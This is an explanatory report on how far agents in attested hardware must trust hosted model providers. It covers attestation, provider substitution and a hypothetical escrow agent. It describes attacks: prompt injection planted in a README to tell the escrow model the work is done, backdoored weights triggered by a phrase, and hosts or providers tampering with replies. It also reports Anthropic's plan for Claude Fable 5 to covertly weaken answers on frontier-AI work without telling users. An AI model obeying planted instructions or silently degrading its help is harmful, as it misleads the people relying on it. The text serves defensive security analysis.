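# Trusting a model provider's API when an agent runs in a verified environment

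## An agent in attested hardware that calls an outside model

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next step and then carries out that step, such as running a command or paying an invoice. People who depend on an agent that someone else operates cannot see the machine it runs on, so they cannot tell whether the operator has altered the program or is typing the answers by hand. Chip makers and cloud companies sell a partial remedy called a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave. This is a part of a computer whose hardware keeps the machine's operator from reading or changing the program inside it. A TEE can also produce a signed statement of which program is running, and an outsider can check that statement from anywhere. This is called remote attestation.

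Many agents send text over the internet to a provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers, and act on the reply. The attestation covers the agent's program but nothing beyond the network call. Anyone who acts on the agent's decisions (the relying party) must therefore also trust the provider to run the promised model, unaltered, on the request it received. How far evidence can replace that trust depends on how the system's parts connect, starting with the agent's own loop.

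### The agent loop and the hosted model

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works, and other agents follow much the same pattern. The agent's code assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as an instruction to list the files in a folder. For a tool call, the agent's code runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of passes in a single turn of conversation. The model only receives and returns text, and the agent's code turns some of that text into actions.

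The agent reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), here a web address that accepts a structured request and returns a structured reply. A Codex request contains instructions, a list of available tools and the whole conversation so far. OpenAI's server arranges these parts into the final prompt and adds a system message, which it controls and which has the highest priority. Even a log of every byte the agent sends would therefore not be a full record of what the model received.

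The API's reply can also include encrypted reasoning items that only the server can decrypt. The agent sends these back with its next request. When a conversation grows too long, the API can compress it into a shorter list that also contains an encrypted item. An agent that relies on these items holds part of its working memory in a form its own code cannot inspect.

### The enclave and its one way out

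Nitro Enclaves, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is the TEE this section mentions most. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, an enclave is a separate virtual machine that takes its processors and memory from a rented computer, the parent instance. It has no persistent storage, login or network connection of its own, and even an administrator with full rights on the parent instance cannot access the data inside.

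An agent in such an enclave still has to reach its model. AWS's *Nitro Enclaves concepts* describes only one channel, a local socket to the parent instance, so every API call passes through the machine whose operator the enclave is meant to exclude. That operator, the host, can drop the traffic or end the enclave by stopping the parent instance. The enclave can prevent the host from reading or rewriting the traffic by encrypting it before it leaves.

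An agent usually protects its connection to an outside model with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind secure web pages. Under the current standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the server must authenticate itself, only the two ends can read the data, and they can detect any change made on the way. These properties should hold against an attacker with complete control of the network, which is roughly the position of a hostile host. The two ends first run a handshake, in which they agree on keys and the server presents a certificate of its identity. They then use the keys to protect each record they exchange.

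The standard lets application designers decide how to interpret certificates. For an enclave agent, the program inside the enclave has to check certificates against those the builder put into its image. If the parent instance did the checking, the host could point the agent at a fake API.

TLS protects text in transit between two endpoints but doesn't verify how either endpoint obtained it. Many agents connect to a gateway, a reseller or router that forwards requests to providers, rather than directly to a provider. The agent's TLS connection then ends at the gateway, which reads the request unencrypted and opens a new connection to forward it.

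### Remote attestation, step by step

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) provides the standard vocabulary. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party uses the result to decide what to do. The architecture distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of the system, from trust, a choice somebody makes about it. A user who personally checks an agent's attestation is both verifier and relying party.

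In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) apply the procedure to a real agent. They are concerned that a developer could advertise a guardrail, a filter that screens an agent's inputs and outputs for safety, and then skip or weaken it. They want users to be able to catch this without the developer having to publish the agent.

1. The developer takes a public program *f*, which contains the guardrail and passes all of the agent's inputs and outputs through it.
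2. As the enclave loads *f*, the platform computes a measurement *m*, a hash of the program. A hash is a short fingerprint, and a change to one line of the code yields a different one. Only afterwards does *f* load the developer's private agent, as a secret input *s*.
3. A user sends a message *x*. The program runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains a response *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*).
4. The program computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*) and requests an attestation document. The platform puts *m* and *d* into the document and signs it.
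5. The user receives *r* with the document and makes three checks. The signature must lead back, through a chain of certificates, to the platform's published root. The value *m* must match the one the user expects for the public source code. And *d* must equal the hash of the message the user sent and the response that arrived.

The signature covers the measurement *m*, so the program that ran was *f*. Because *f* is public, anyone can read in its source that it writes the true *x* and *r* into *d*, rather than another pair the operator supplied. But *m* does not cover the private agent, so the developer could swap the agent's prompt for a worse one without changing the measurement.

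On AWS, the Nitro Hypervisor, the layer that separates the virtual machines, signs the attestation document, so "the hardware signs" means that Amazon's platform signs. Jin and colleagues say they trust AWS to measure the code correctly and protect the keys. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists separate hashes for the whole image, the kernel and the application, plus others that identify the parent instance, its access role and the certificate that signed the image. An enclave started in debug mode produces documents in which all of these values are zeros, so a verifier has to compare the values with the expected ones as well as check the signature. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* describes an optional field for a nonce, a random number that the verifier picks. If nobody checks a nonce or the document's timestamp, an operator can present an old attestation as current.

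The test agent was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs tools and chats with people on messaging platforms, and it called OpenAI's GPT-5.1 through an external API. Inside the enclave, a small proxy server appeared to the agent as the only available model, so every exchange had to go through the guardrail. Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of cheating by changing a line of the guardrail's code (10 trials), a random byte of the attestation document (100 trials), or the response shown to the user (100 trials). Verification caught every case. This is good evidence that the implementation works, since these are the changes that a correct hash and signature must catch. None of the simulated attacks involved the model API.

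Jin and colleagues report that the protection added an average overhead of 34%, from extra encryption and network proxies. Their four measurements range from 25% to 38% and average about 30%, while the two on ToxicChat, a dataset of user prompts, average 34%. Individual timings also varied a lot (generating a ToxicChat response in the enclave took 2.8 seconds, with a spread of 1.7), so the data support only a rough estimate of "about a third slower". Producing an attestation added 0.1 seconds, and checking one took 0.005 seconds. The machine cost 19 cents an hour, compared with one cent for an ordinary instance that can run OpenClaw, because the entire guardrail runtime has to fit in the enclave's memory.

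In the chat version of this design, where users ask the bot for an attestation in conversation, the commitment *d* leaves out the user's message *x*. The document still proves that the response came out of the guarded program, but not which question it answered. That may be tolerable for investment tips on Telegram, but a builder who copies the design for an agent whose whole response is "yes, pay" would let someone attach a genuine approval to the wrong request.

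The title's "what not to trust" refers mainly to the guardrail's own quality. Llama Guard 3, the safety classifier in the experiments, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and a malicious developer can study a public guardrail and learn to evade it. Llama Guard 3 also ran outside the enclave. The program called it through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, so the attestation establishes only that the published code sent a query to OpenRouter and applied the verdict it received. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that the public code shows which APIs the program calls and with what protections, and that "whether to trust the external APIs is a choice for the verifier."

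### TEE_HEE and the rented brain

The same gap appeared in an earlier project, TEE_HEE, an agent with its own account on X. It was built by people from the AI company Nous Research and from Teleport and Flashbots, two groups that work on cryptographic systems. Nous Research's list of releases dates it to October 29, 2024. Its makers wanted to rule out what they called the "mechanical turk problem". Other popular AI accounts of the time depended on a person to copy and post the model's text, and followers couldn't tell whether that person also wrote some of it.

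The developers arranged never to know the new passwords to the agent's accounts, because a promise to forget them would not have helped. Their program ran in a TEE based on Intel TDX and operated a web browser from inside it. The developers gave it the login for an email account. It checked that the account had no recovery options, then changed the password to one it had just generated. Next it logged in to X, set a new password there too, switched the linked email address to the one it now controlled, and removed phone numbers, connected apps and open sessions. After that, the developers could not log in or reset the password. The program also generated an Ethereum wallet key that never left the TEE.

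The proof depended largely on the timing of the attestation. The program requested it immediately after resetting the password and included the account's name in the signed data. Anyone who had read the public code could conclude from a valid attestation with that name that the program had already taken over the account. Sole control lasted only seven days, after which the program released the credentials to the developers so that they could recover the account or move it to a new AI.

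Nous Research's write-up divides an agent into memory, event loop, accounts and "brain" (the model), and argues that every part has to be free of human interference. The makers put the first three in the TEE. For the model, they were "explicitly relying on trusting OpenRouter for faithfully executing our foundation model queries". They deserve credit for admitting this, but it is a large exception. The attestation ruled out the developers secretly writing the posts, at least for a week, but it did not rule out interference by someone at OpenRouter or the services behind it. The enclave would have posted a sentence typed by a person there just as it would have posted one from the model.

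### The escrow agent

An agent that settles payments can do more damage than one that writes a rude post on X, and the parts for such a payment agent already exist. The documentation for Arc, a blockchain from the digital-dollar company Circle, includes a sample escrow application. A freelancer uploads finished work, an OpenAI vision model judges it against the agreed criteria, and a contract on the blockchain then pays the freelancer or refunds the client. Solv Labs' *Pay with confidence* (2026) describes a payment system for agents in which an AWS enclave attests each transaction.

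In a hypothetical case, a buyer hires a contractor to write software for 100,000 dollars, and neither wants the other to hold the money. They agree to let an agent hold it. The agent runs in an enclave, and its program is public. When the program starts, it generates the key to a wallet, as TEE_HEE did, and includes the wallet's address in its attestation. The buyer checks the attestation and sends the money to the wallet. When the contractor delivers the work, the program sends it to a hosted model with the contract and a fixed question, "Does the work meet the contract?" The program accepts only RELEASE or HOLD as a reply. If the reply is RELEASE, it signs a transfer of the full sum to the contractor.

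| Step | Where it happens | What buyer and contractor can check |
|---|---|---|
| The published program starts | Enclave | The signed measurement *m* |
| The program creates the wallet key | Enclave | The wallet address in the signed document |
| Contract and delivery (*x*) arrive | Through the host | A hash of the text as it arrived, not whether the text is true |
| The program builds a request (*q*) | Enclave | The public source code |
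| The request travels to the API | Host's network, then the internet | The certificate check in the public source code |
| A server adds its own instructions, runs a model and returns a reply (*a*) | Provider's machines | Nothing beyond the provider's word |
| The program reads *a* and makes its decision (*r*) | Enclave | The public source code and a signed hash of the exchange |

Attestation does not cover what happens between the request leaving the enclave and the reply arriving. In the notation of Jin and colleagues, the program now computes *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*, *a*) instead of *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*), where *a* is the reply from an outside computer. A builder can extend the commitment to include both the request *q* and the reply, giving *d* = Hash(*x*, *q*, *a*, *r*), which fits in the attestation document's data field. After a dispute, both parties could then establish what the agent asked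 and what reply it got, but not that the promised model produced *a* from *q*.

Suppose the honest reply would have been HOLD. If the host changes the agent's decision to RELEASE after it leaves the enclave, the hash no longer matches and the buyer notices, as in the simulated attacks. But if someone at the provider changes HOLD to RELEASE before the reply enters the enclave, the signature is valid, *m* is right, *d* matches, and the contractor receives 100,000 dollars. A cheaper model that misreads the contract would have the same effect, even if no one meant to harm the buyer.

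*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of how agents can prove what they are, treats attesting an agent's code and attesting that a specific model produced a specific output as separate problems. Enclaves can in principle do both. *VET Your Agent* (2025) finds them well suited to agents that run an open model locally, but notes that an agent built on an API would need the provider to change its serving systems, a change the agent's builder cannot make.

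## Listing what must be trusted

The buyer and the contractor cannot remove the provider from the escrow agent, but they can list what they trust it to do. Security engineers call such a list a trust model. It names every part that must work as expected and states what happens if one doesn't. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), which proposes a way to sign what agents produce, contains a compact example. The trusted parts are the software that observes and signs an agent's output, that software's private key, the registry that admits signers, and the program that checks the signatures. Everything else, including the agents, may be malicious, and a table gives the consequence of violating each trust assumption.

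That design can leave the agents off the list because its signatures only establish who released which bytes. The escrow agent pays out based on the content of the verdict, so its list must include the model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, also counts the model's weights and system prompt in the trusted computing base, the components whose compromise undermines the system's security. It also calls the model an "untrusted code generator" and says a program should validate the model's output before it is executed. That works for a shell command, which a program can compare with an approved list. But RELEASE and HOLD are both permitted replies, and the program can't tell which is correct without judging the contract itself.

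The list must also name the right companies. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) argues that trust must cover everyone who influences an agent's execution. Its example is an analyst agent that combines a provider's model, a fine-tuning add-on from the customer's firm, independent tools and a second agent that retrieves documents. The provider may be two companies. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes the model owner, usually the organisation that trained the model, from the service provider, which supplies the computers. If a cloud company serves another firm's closed model, both firms belong on the list.

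### Provider honesty as a formula

A language model does not have one fixed answer to a request. For each next token (a word or part of a word) it computes a probability for every candidate, the server draws one, and the process repeats until the answer ends. Each request therefore has a probability distribution over whole answers. A provider is honest if its answers satisfy

*y* ~ *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*)

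Here *x* is the exact request, *y* is the answer, and *c* is the promised served configuration: the weights, number format, hidden prompts, filters, routing and the rule for sampling tokens. The sign ~ means "drawn from". (In the escrow agent's commitment, the request was *q* and the answer *a*.)

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) studies how customers could detect model substitution. It frames the problem as comparing two distributions, one for the promised model and one for whatever the provider's servers actually run. An auditor starts from the hypothesis that the two are equal and rejects it only if samples contradict it.

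A single answer can hardly ever show whether the provider was honest, because honesty depends on how the answer was produced, and the text carries little evidence of that. Suppose the promised model, given a flawed delivery, replies HOLD 97 times in 100 and RELEASE three times. A buyer who sees RELEASE can't tell whether the model happened to give its rarer reply or someone at the provider typed it. Repeating the request many times would expose a provider that always returns RELEASE, but only if the provider handles the repeats as it handled the original.

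The other difficulty is *c*. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out in its own test for substitution that an honest endpoint serves the promised model, "but not necessarily the way the auditor would". Different hardware or serving software can shift the probabilities slightly without breaking any promise. In practice the promise is often a set of permitted configurations, and the provider is honest if its answers fit any one of them. A vaguer promise permits more configurations, and a provider that has promised only a model's name can choose among many. For a closed model, the relying party can't specify *c* completely, because the provider publishes neither the weights nor its hidden instructions. The relying party can only record what the provider did promise, such as a dated model version and the sampling settings, and mark the rest as taken on trust.

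### Eight properties and the escrow agent

A provider can break one part of this promise and keep the others, so a useful trust model lists the parts separately. Model identity, configuration, unaltered input, unaltered sampling and equal treatment of callers all follow from the formula. A provider could satisfy the formula without ensuring confidentiality, availability or the absence of hidden behaviour.

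*Model identity* means that the promised weights computed the answer. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a study of gateways, writes ε for the fraction of requests that go to a cheaper model. An honest service has ε = 0, full substitution has ε = 1, and anything between is "dilution". A customer with a million small requests might barely notice a dilution of 5%. The escrow agent settles one contract, so at 5% its users face a one-in-twenty chance that a weaker model makes the only decision they care about. That model might overlook a missing feature, so that the buyer pays for unfinished work, or fail to find a feature that is there, so that the contractor goes unpaid.

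*Configuration* covers everything else in *c*. If a provider adds a filter that blocks discussion of hacking tools, and the contractor has delivered a security scanner, the reply may be a refusal. The program accepts only RELEASE or HOLD, so the money does not move. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* excludes changes in temperature (the amount of randomness in sampling) and reasoning effort (how much reasoning the model does before it answers) from its audit, on the grounds that they don't increase a gateway's profit when it bills by the token. That exclusion makes sense for detecting overcharging but not for an escrow agent, whose buyer loses the same amount whether or not the gateway profits.

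*Unaltered input* means that the model receives all of *x* and nothing that contradicts it. A server that silently cuts long requests could drop the appendix with the acceptance criteria, and even the right model, reasoning soundly, would then judge an incomplete contract. Someone at the provider could also insert a line stating that the buyer has already accepted the work. In both cases the enclave's signed record would still show the original request.

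*Unaltered sampling* means that the server draws the tokens by the promised rule and returns what it drew. A provider still cheats if it generates several answers from the right model and prompt, then returns the one it prefers. If RELEASE has a probability of 3%, the probability of getting it at least once in twenty draws is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%.

*Equal treatment of callers* matters because whoever checks a provider sees only the answers to their own requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) models a provider that substitutes selectively. Writing ρ(*x*) for the probability that request *x* goes to another model, with answer distribution *P*′, the served distribution becomes

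(1 − ρ(*x*)) · *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*) + ρ(*x*) · *P*′(*y* | *x*)

The value of ρ may depend on the prompt and on the past interaction. A provider could set it to 0 for anything that looks like a test and to 1 for requests that mention a large payment. Auditors would then find nothing wrong, while the escrow agent would never reach the promised model. The paper proposes testing with prompts that look like ordinary traffic. The escrow agent is especially vulnerable because its source code is public and contains the fixed question "Does the work meet the contract?", so a provider could identify its requests with a text search.

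*Confidentiality* means that the provider uses the request only to produce the answer and for any other purposes the caller has agreed to. The escrow agent's request contains the contractor's software, which nobody has paid for yet. If the code leaks to the buyer at this stage, the buyer has the software without paying and has no reason to care about the verdict.

*Availability* means that the provider answers in time. If the provider suspends the account or retires the model, the program gets no verdict, and the money can stay locked in a wallet whose key exists only inside the enclave. A builder will therefore want a rule for what happens after, say, thirty days without a reply, but the party it favours would then benefit from an outage.

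Finally, *no hidden behaviour* is a condition on the weights. Weights could be trained to answer RELEASE whenever a certain phrase appears in the delivery, and a contractor who knew the phrase could hide it in a code comment. A provider that served those weights faithfully would still be honest by the formula, because the phrase's effect is part of *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*).

A contractor can try a simpler attack that needs no help from the provider or the training process. *SoK* describes an attacker who puts an instruction addressed to the AI in a project's README file, so that an agent asked to set up the project downloads a malicious program. The contractor could use the same trick to tell the escrow agent's model that the work is complete. If the trick works, all eight properties hold and the verdict is still wrong, so the trust model needs a separate line for the model's judgement.

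### What a composed proof covers

Some of these properties can be proved instead of trusted, and different parts of an agent will usually need different proofs. *VET Your Agent* analyzes how much assurance a combination of proofs gives. It starts from an agent identity document, which lists the model and every tool, and how a verifier can check the output of each. A hash of the document serves as the agent's identity.

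Each method of proof withstands some attackers and not others. Its adversary class is the set of attackers it withstands. The composition theorem in *VET Your Agent* gives the class for the whole agent:

Adv(agent) = Adv(model) ∩ Adv(tool 1) ∩ … ∩ Adv(tool *n*)

The sign ∩ stands for intersection, so the composed proof holds only against the set of attackers that every component's proof withstands. For example, an agent might read market prices through an enclave and prove its exchanges with the model through a notary, an outside party that signs a record of the connection. The enclave's proof holds against an attacker who can corrupt the notary but can't break the enclave's hardware, and the notary's proof holds against one who can break the hardware but can't corrupt the notary. The composed proof holds against neither attacker. Adding another proven component can shrink this set of attackers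 but can't enlarge it.

The argument is by contradiction. Suppose a verifier accepts an output the agent never produced. The verifier has checked that the pieces of the transcript fit together, so at least one component's proof must be a forgery. But the attacker belongs to every component's adversary class, so such a forgery should succeed with only negligible probability. If an attacker can forge any one proof with a probability of at most δ, the total risk for a run with 300 proofs is at most 300δ, which is still tiny for sound cryptography. In practice, the theorem means that a trust model must list everything that any component's proof relies on.

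The formal definition in *VET Your Agent* requires proof that the promised model computed the output from the transcript, and with such proof the theorem would cover the provider. For a hosted model, however, the implementation proves only that a reply came from a particular web service. *VET Your Agent* therefore assumes that every external component, including language models, "behaves according to its specified interface". Faulty components, and collusion between them and the host, are out of scope.

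The sample identity document for a trading agent names the model `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, OpenAI's web address and a notary's public key. A verifier can use the key to check that a reply came from that address, but cannot check that the named model produced it. A relying party who sees a valid proof from such an agent should therefore still list "the provider runs the promised model" among the things taken on trust. This is not a flaw in the theorem, because *VET Your Agent* aims to protect users from a malicious host and states this assumption openly.

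*VET Your Agent* also doesn't guarantee that outputs arrive, and it allows for a host that observes, delays or reorders them. Such a host can influence the escrow agent's decision as well as delay it. TLS hides a message's content but not its length, unless the sender adds padding, and HOLD is shorter than RELEASE. If the program retries whenever a reply goes missing, a host colluding with the contractor could drop the short replies until a long one comes through, and every proof in the final record would still be valid. The program can't fix this just by padding its own messages, because the revealing one comes from the provider. It would be safer for the program to treat a missing reply as a HOLD.

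### Three ways to reach a model

How much must be trusted depends mostly on where the model runs. The table compares an agent that runs an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) inside its own TEE with agents that call a closed model directly or through a gateway. The TEE column assumes that the attested program checks a hash of the weights and that the whole computation runs in protected hardware.

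| Property | Open weights inside the TEE | Direct call to a provider | Call through a gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Chip maker and platform that sign the attestation | Provider | Gateway and provider |
| Configuration | Same signers, since the settings are in the public code | Provider | Gateway and provider, either of which can add instructions |
| Unaltered input | Same signers | Provider, once TLS has delivered the request | Gateway, which can rewrite the request, and provider |
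| Unaltered sampling | Same signers | Provider | Provider, and gateway, which can ask repeatedly and choose |
| Equal treatment of callers | Same signers, since every caller can check for the same program | Provider, which knows the account | Gateway, which knows the account, and provider, which may not |
| Confidentiality | TEE hardware | Provider | Gateway and provider |
| Availability | Host | Host and provider | Host, gateway and provider |
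| No hidden behaviour | Whoever trained the weights | Whoever trained the weights | Whoever trained the weights |

For a direct call, Jin and colleagues note that the certificate check inside the enclave can prove that the request reached the genuine API. Everything after that point belongs in the provider's column. The bottom row is the same in all three set-ups because a TEE can prove which weights ran, but not whether they contain a hidden trigger.

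NEAR is a blockchain whose developers also build tools for agents. Its documentation, *AI Inference*, describes two ways to obtain a model's answers. The first is NEAR AI Cloud, which runs models in TEEs and supplies cryptographic proof that the input stayed private and that the intended model produced the output. The documentation tells developers to verify the attestations in their agent. The second is to use another provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, in which case developers "need to place a certain level of trust in the provider" on both points.

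The NEAR AI name doesn't show which case applies, because the company also forwards requests to closed models. When NEAR AI (2026) announced access to ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview through a gateway inside a TEE, it promised "zero visibility to providers". According to its *Privacy Policy* (2026), however, when a user selects a third party's model, the upstream provider may receive the prompt's content but not the user's identity, account data or IP address. The policy must be more accurate, since an ordinary model server has to read a prompt to answer it. The gateway provides anonymity, which helps somewhat with equal treatment because the provider can't single out an account, but the escrow agent's fixed question would still identify it.

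NEAR AI (2026) states in its terms of service that third-party models are not part of the service and that their owners' terms apply to them. The company may suspend a customer without notice if, for example, it suspects unauthorised access. The availability of an escrow agent that uses the gateway therefore depends on decisions by both NEAR AI and the model's owner.

Models that run in TEEs and external models look almost the same to someone building an agent. The programming library ReqLLM sends requests for both to one web address in the same format, according to its *NEAR AI Cloud* documentation. Two fields in the model catalogue, `verifiable` and `attestationSupported`, distinguish them. Changing a model's name in a settings file can therefore switch an agent from a model that can be verified to one that must be trusted, and the agent will keep working as before.

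Proof also helps an agent only if the agent checks it. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests the attestations of several such services every day, reports that on May 5, 2026, a client asked NEAR AI's service for DeepSeek-V3.1 and silently got Qwen3.5-122B instead. The client noticed because it compared the model name in the attestation data with the one it had requested. An escrow agent that skipped this check would have taken its verdict from the wrong model.

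### A secret the enclave promises to delete

Some designs depend entirely on confidentiality. An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to describe it to a buyer, who can then use it without paying. Economists call this Arrow's disclosure paradox. In *NDAI*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose to solve it with AI agents in a TEE. Later work calls this arrangement an NDAI zone, a play on NDA (non-disclosure agreement).

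In the model, an idea is worth ω to a buyer who invests in it, while an inventor working alone can realise only a fraction α of that value. Say ω is one million dollars and α is 0.4. Without protection, the buyer would take whatever the inventor revealed, so the inventor reveals nothing and makes 400,000 dollars alone. In an NDAI zone, the trade goes as follows.

1. The inventor gives the idea to a selling agent, and the buyer gives a buying agent a maximum budget. Both agents run inside the TEE.
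2. The selling agent reveals the idea to the buying agent, and they bargain over a price.
3. If both accept, the TEE releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the inventor.
4. If either one exits, or time runs out, the TEE deletes the session.

The agents split the gain from trade equally, so the inventor gets a share of (1 + α)/2, or 700,000 dollars, and the buyer gets 300,000. Both do better than they would without a deal. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure is the only equilibrium when the hardware is secure and the agents faithfully pursue their owners' interests.

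The proof treats the agents as programs that run entirely inside the TEE. If the selling agent instead calls a hosted model, it sends the idea to the provider in a prompt when it bargains. If the talks fail, the enclave deletes every copy it controls, but it cannot delete the copy on the provider's machines. If both agents use the same provider, that provider has also received the buyer's budget and the inventor's lowest acceptable price.

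The provider decides how long to keep that copy. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), in effect since June 9, 2026, sets a 30-day retention period for prompts to its most capable models, and for their outputs, on every platform that offers them. A separate Anthropic support page allows longer retention where a safety investigation or a legal duty requires it. In September, Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that Anthropic was backing away from the requirement for enterprise customers after they objected. Anthropic has since described a system that lets organisations keep the retained monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control, which is due to arrive in phases from the fall of 2026.

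The policy changed direction within three months, and an NDAI zone's attestation would have looked the same throughout. Even a provider that stores nothing has to read the prompt, and the inventor has to trust that it keeps no copy. The inventor therefore still relies on a contract with a company, which the TEE was supposed to replace.

Stephenson and colleagues consider dishonest operators of TEEs, and regard a secret as safe if an operator can't expect to profit from stealing it. For one operator and a secret worth ω, with a probability *p* of getting caught and a penalty *C*, the condition is (1 − *p*)ω ≤ *pC*, so the secret may be worth at most *pC*/(1 − *p*). (For secrets split among several TEEs, their inequality and their solution use different probabilities of detection, but with one TEE the two agree.) With a penalty of one million dollars, a 50% chance of detection protects a secret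 worth up to a million dollars, while a 1% chance protects one worth up to about 10,000 dollars. They argue that breaking into a TEE tends to leave traces, which makes detection more likely. A provider can read a prompt it was sent without breaking into anything, so *p* may be close to zero. Splitting the secret among several TEEs doesn't help either once an agent has put all of it into one prompt.

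They also show that the arrangement still works when the agents make mistakes. In one example, where the inventor receives 60% of the value, the buyer's expected gain stays positive until the error measure reaches 0.6 with a cap on the budget, or 0.4 without one. But these errors are random and average zero, whereas a provider that altered the replies could push every price towards the cap.

### What a model can learn about where it runs

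An NDAI zone also needs agents that speak freely when they are safe and hold back when they are not. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) first had language models play the board game Diplomacy with private talks on the NDAI pattern. The players formed fewer and weaker alliances than with ordinary negotiation, although the promise of secrecy should have encouraged alliances. Bottazzi and Park suspected that the models could not tell a protected environment from an unprotected one. A model performs the same computation in a TEE as on any other server, and its only information about its surroundings comes from its context, the text it receives with a request.

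In the test, a model played a seller's agent answering an investor's question about an invention. The test covered every combination of 10 models, 10 inventions and 4 scenarios, with 5 runs of each, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored how much of the invention each reply revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the prompt claimed | Result of the attestation tool | Mean disclosure |
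|---|---|---|
| No TEE | No tool | 0.303 |
| TEE | No tool | 0.445 |
| TEE | Valid | 0.468 |
| TEE | Invalid | 0.091 |

Claiming a TEE without attestation raised disclosure by almost half. A valid attestation, which should count for much more, added only 5% to that. This small average combines large changes in opposite directions. With a valid attestation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.237 to 0.640, while Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 0.569 to 0.163. Overall, seven models disclosed more and three disclosed less. With an invalid attestation, all ten disclosed less than they had with the claim alone.

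As Bottazzi and Park acknowledge, disclosure is an imperfect measure of how a model judges its surroundings, since a model may have other reasons to withhold information. The scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the ten sellers, and newer models may weigh the evidence differently. The finding that models react strongly to a failed check is better supported than any ranking of the models, because it held for all ten.

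To save money and time, Bottazzi and Park ran none of the sellers in a TEE and had the attestation tool return a prepared result. The models received a false statement about their environment and, on average, disclosed more because of it. A provider could mislead a model in the same way, because its server assembles the final prompt. It could add a claim that the conversation is private or change an "invalid" from the attestation tool to "valid". In the pooled results, disclosure was 0.091 when the tool returned "invalid" and 0.468 when it returned "valid". The model can't detect such tampering by running the tool again, because the second result passes through the same server. The enclave's own program should therefore do the check, since it can verify a signature in code and keep the secret out of the prompt if verification fails.

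## What providers and resellers have been seen to change

A provider could break any of the eight properties, and documented cases give some idea of how often each failure happens. The cases involve four kinds of conduct. A provider may disclose a policy of blocking or rerouting certain requests, change the served configuration on purpose without telling anyone, or damage it by accident. A seller commits fraud if it knowingly charges for one model and serves another. All four may look the same to the customer, who gets a worse answer than they should.

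### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the difference is that Fable 5 has extra classifiers, programs that scan requests for topics such as cyberattacks or dangerous biology. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice.

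The first version of the system card made an exception for one topic, the development of frontier AI models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the passage. If someone asked for help with, say, designing AI chips or training a model across many machines, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, and the user would not see a notice. Anthropic named three methods:

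- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- A steering vector is a set of numbers that the server adds to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains the model by adjusting only a small number of weights.

Prompt modification breaks the property of unaltered input, and a steering vector breaks configuration. Fine-tuning breaks model identity, because the promised weights no longer produce the answer. Anthropic expected these measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The risk to a random customer was tiny, but if the affected group made up 0.1% of organisations and sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguards would have weakened about 30% of its requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes another line from the passage,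 which promised that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests". That promise is hard to reconcile with measures designed to make its help less effective.

Anthropic restricted this work because it worried about speeding up other developers, whose models might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this danger was. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and it wanted to avoid helping the people most willing to break those terms. In a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Anthropic said it hid the restriction because users can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so a visible one has to be robust, and that takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can target requests more narrowly, which let it launch quickly with very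 few false positives.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected the objections. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way to leading models for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would increase the imbalance of power by using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared the effect on research that applies AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

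*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that Anthropic may legitimately keep others from building frontier models with Fable, but made a serious mistake in hiding the restriction. For anyone who relies on an agent, the secrecy is the worse problem, because the agent's program can record a refusal and respond to it but can't recognise a deliberately weakened answer.

Anthropic apologised within two days, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It also replaced the passage in the system card and recorded the change in a changelog entry dated June 11. The case falls between two of the four kinds of conduct because Anthropic disclosed the policy but meant to hide each use of it. The critics learned about the policy from Anthropic's own document, not by detecting a weakened answer.

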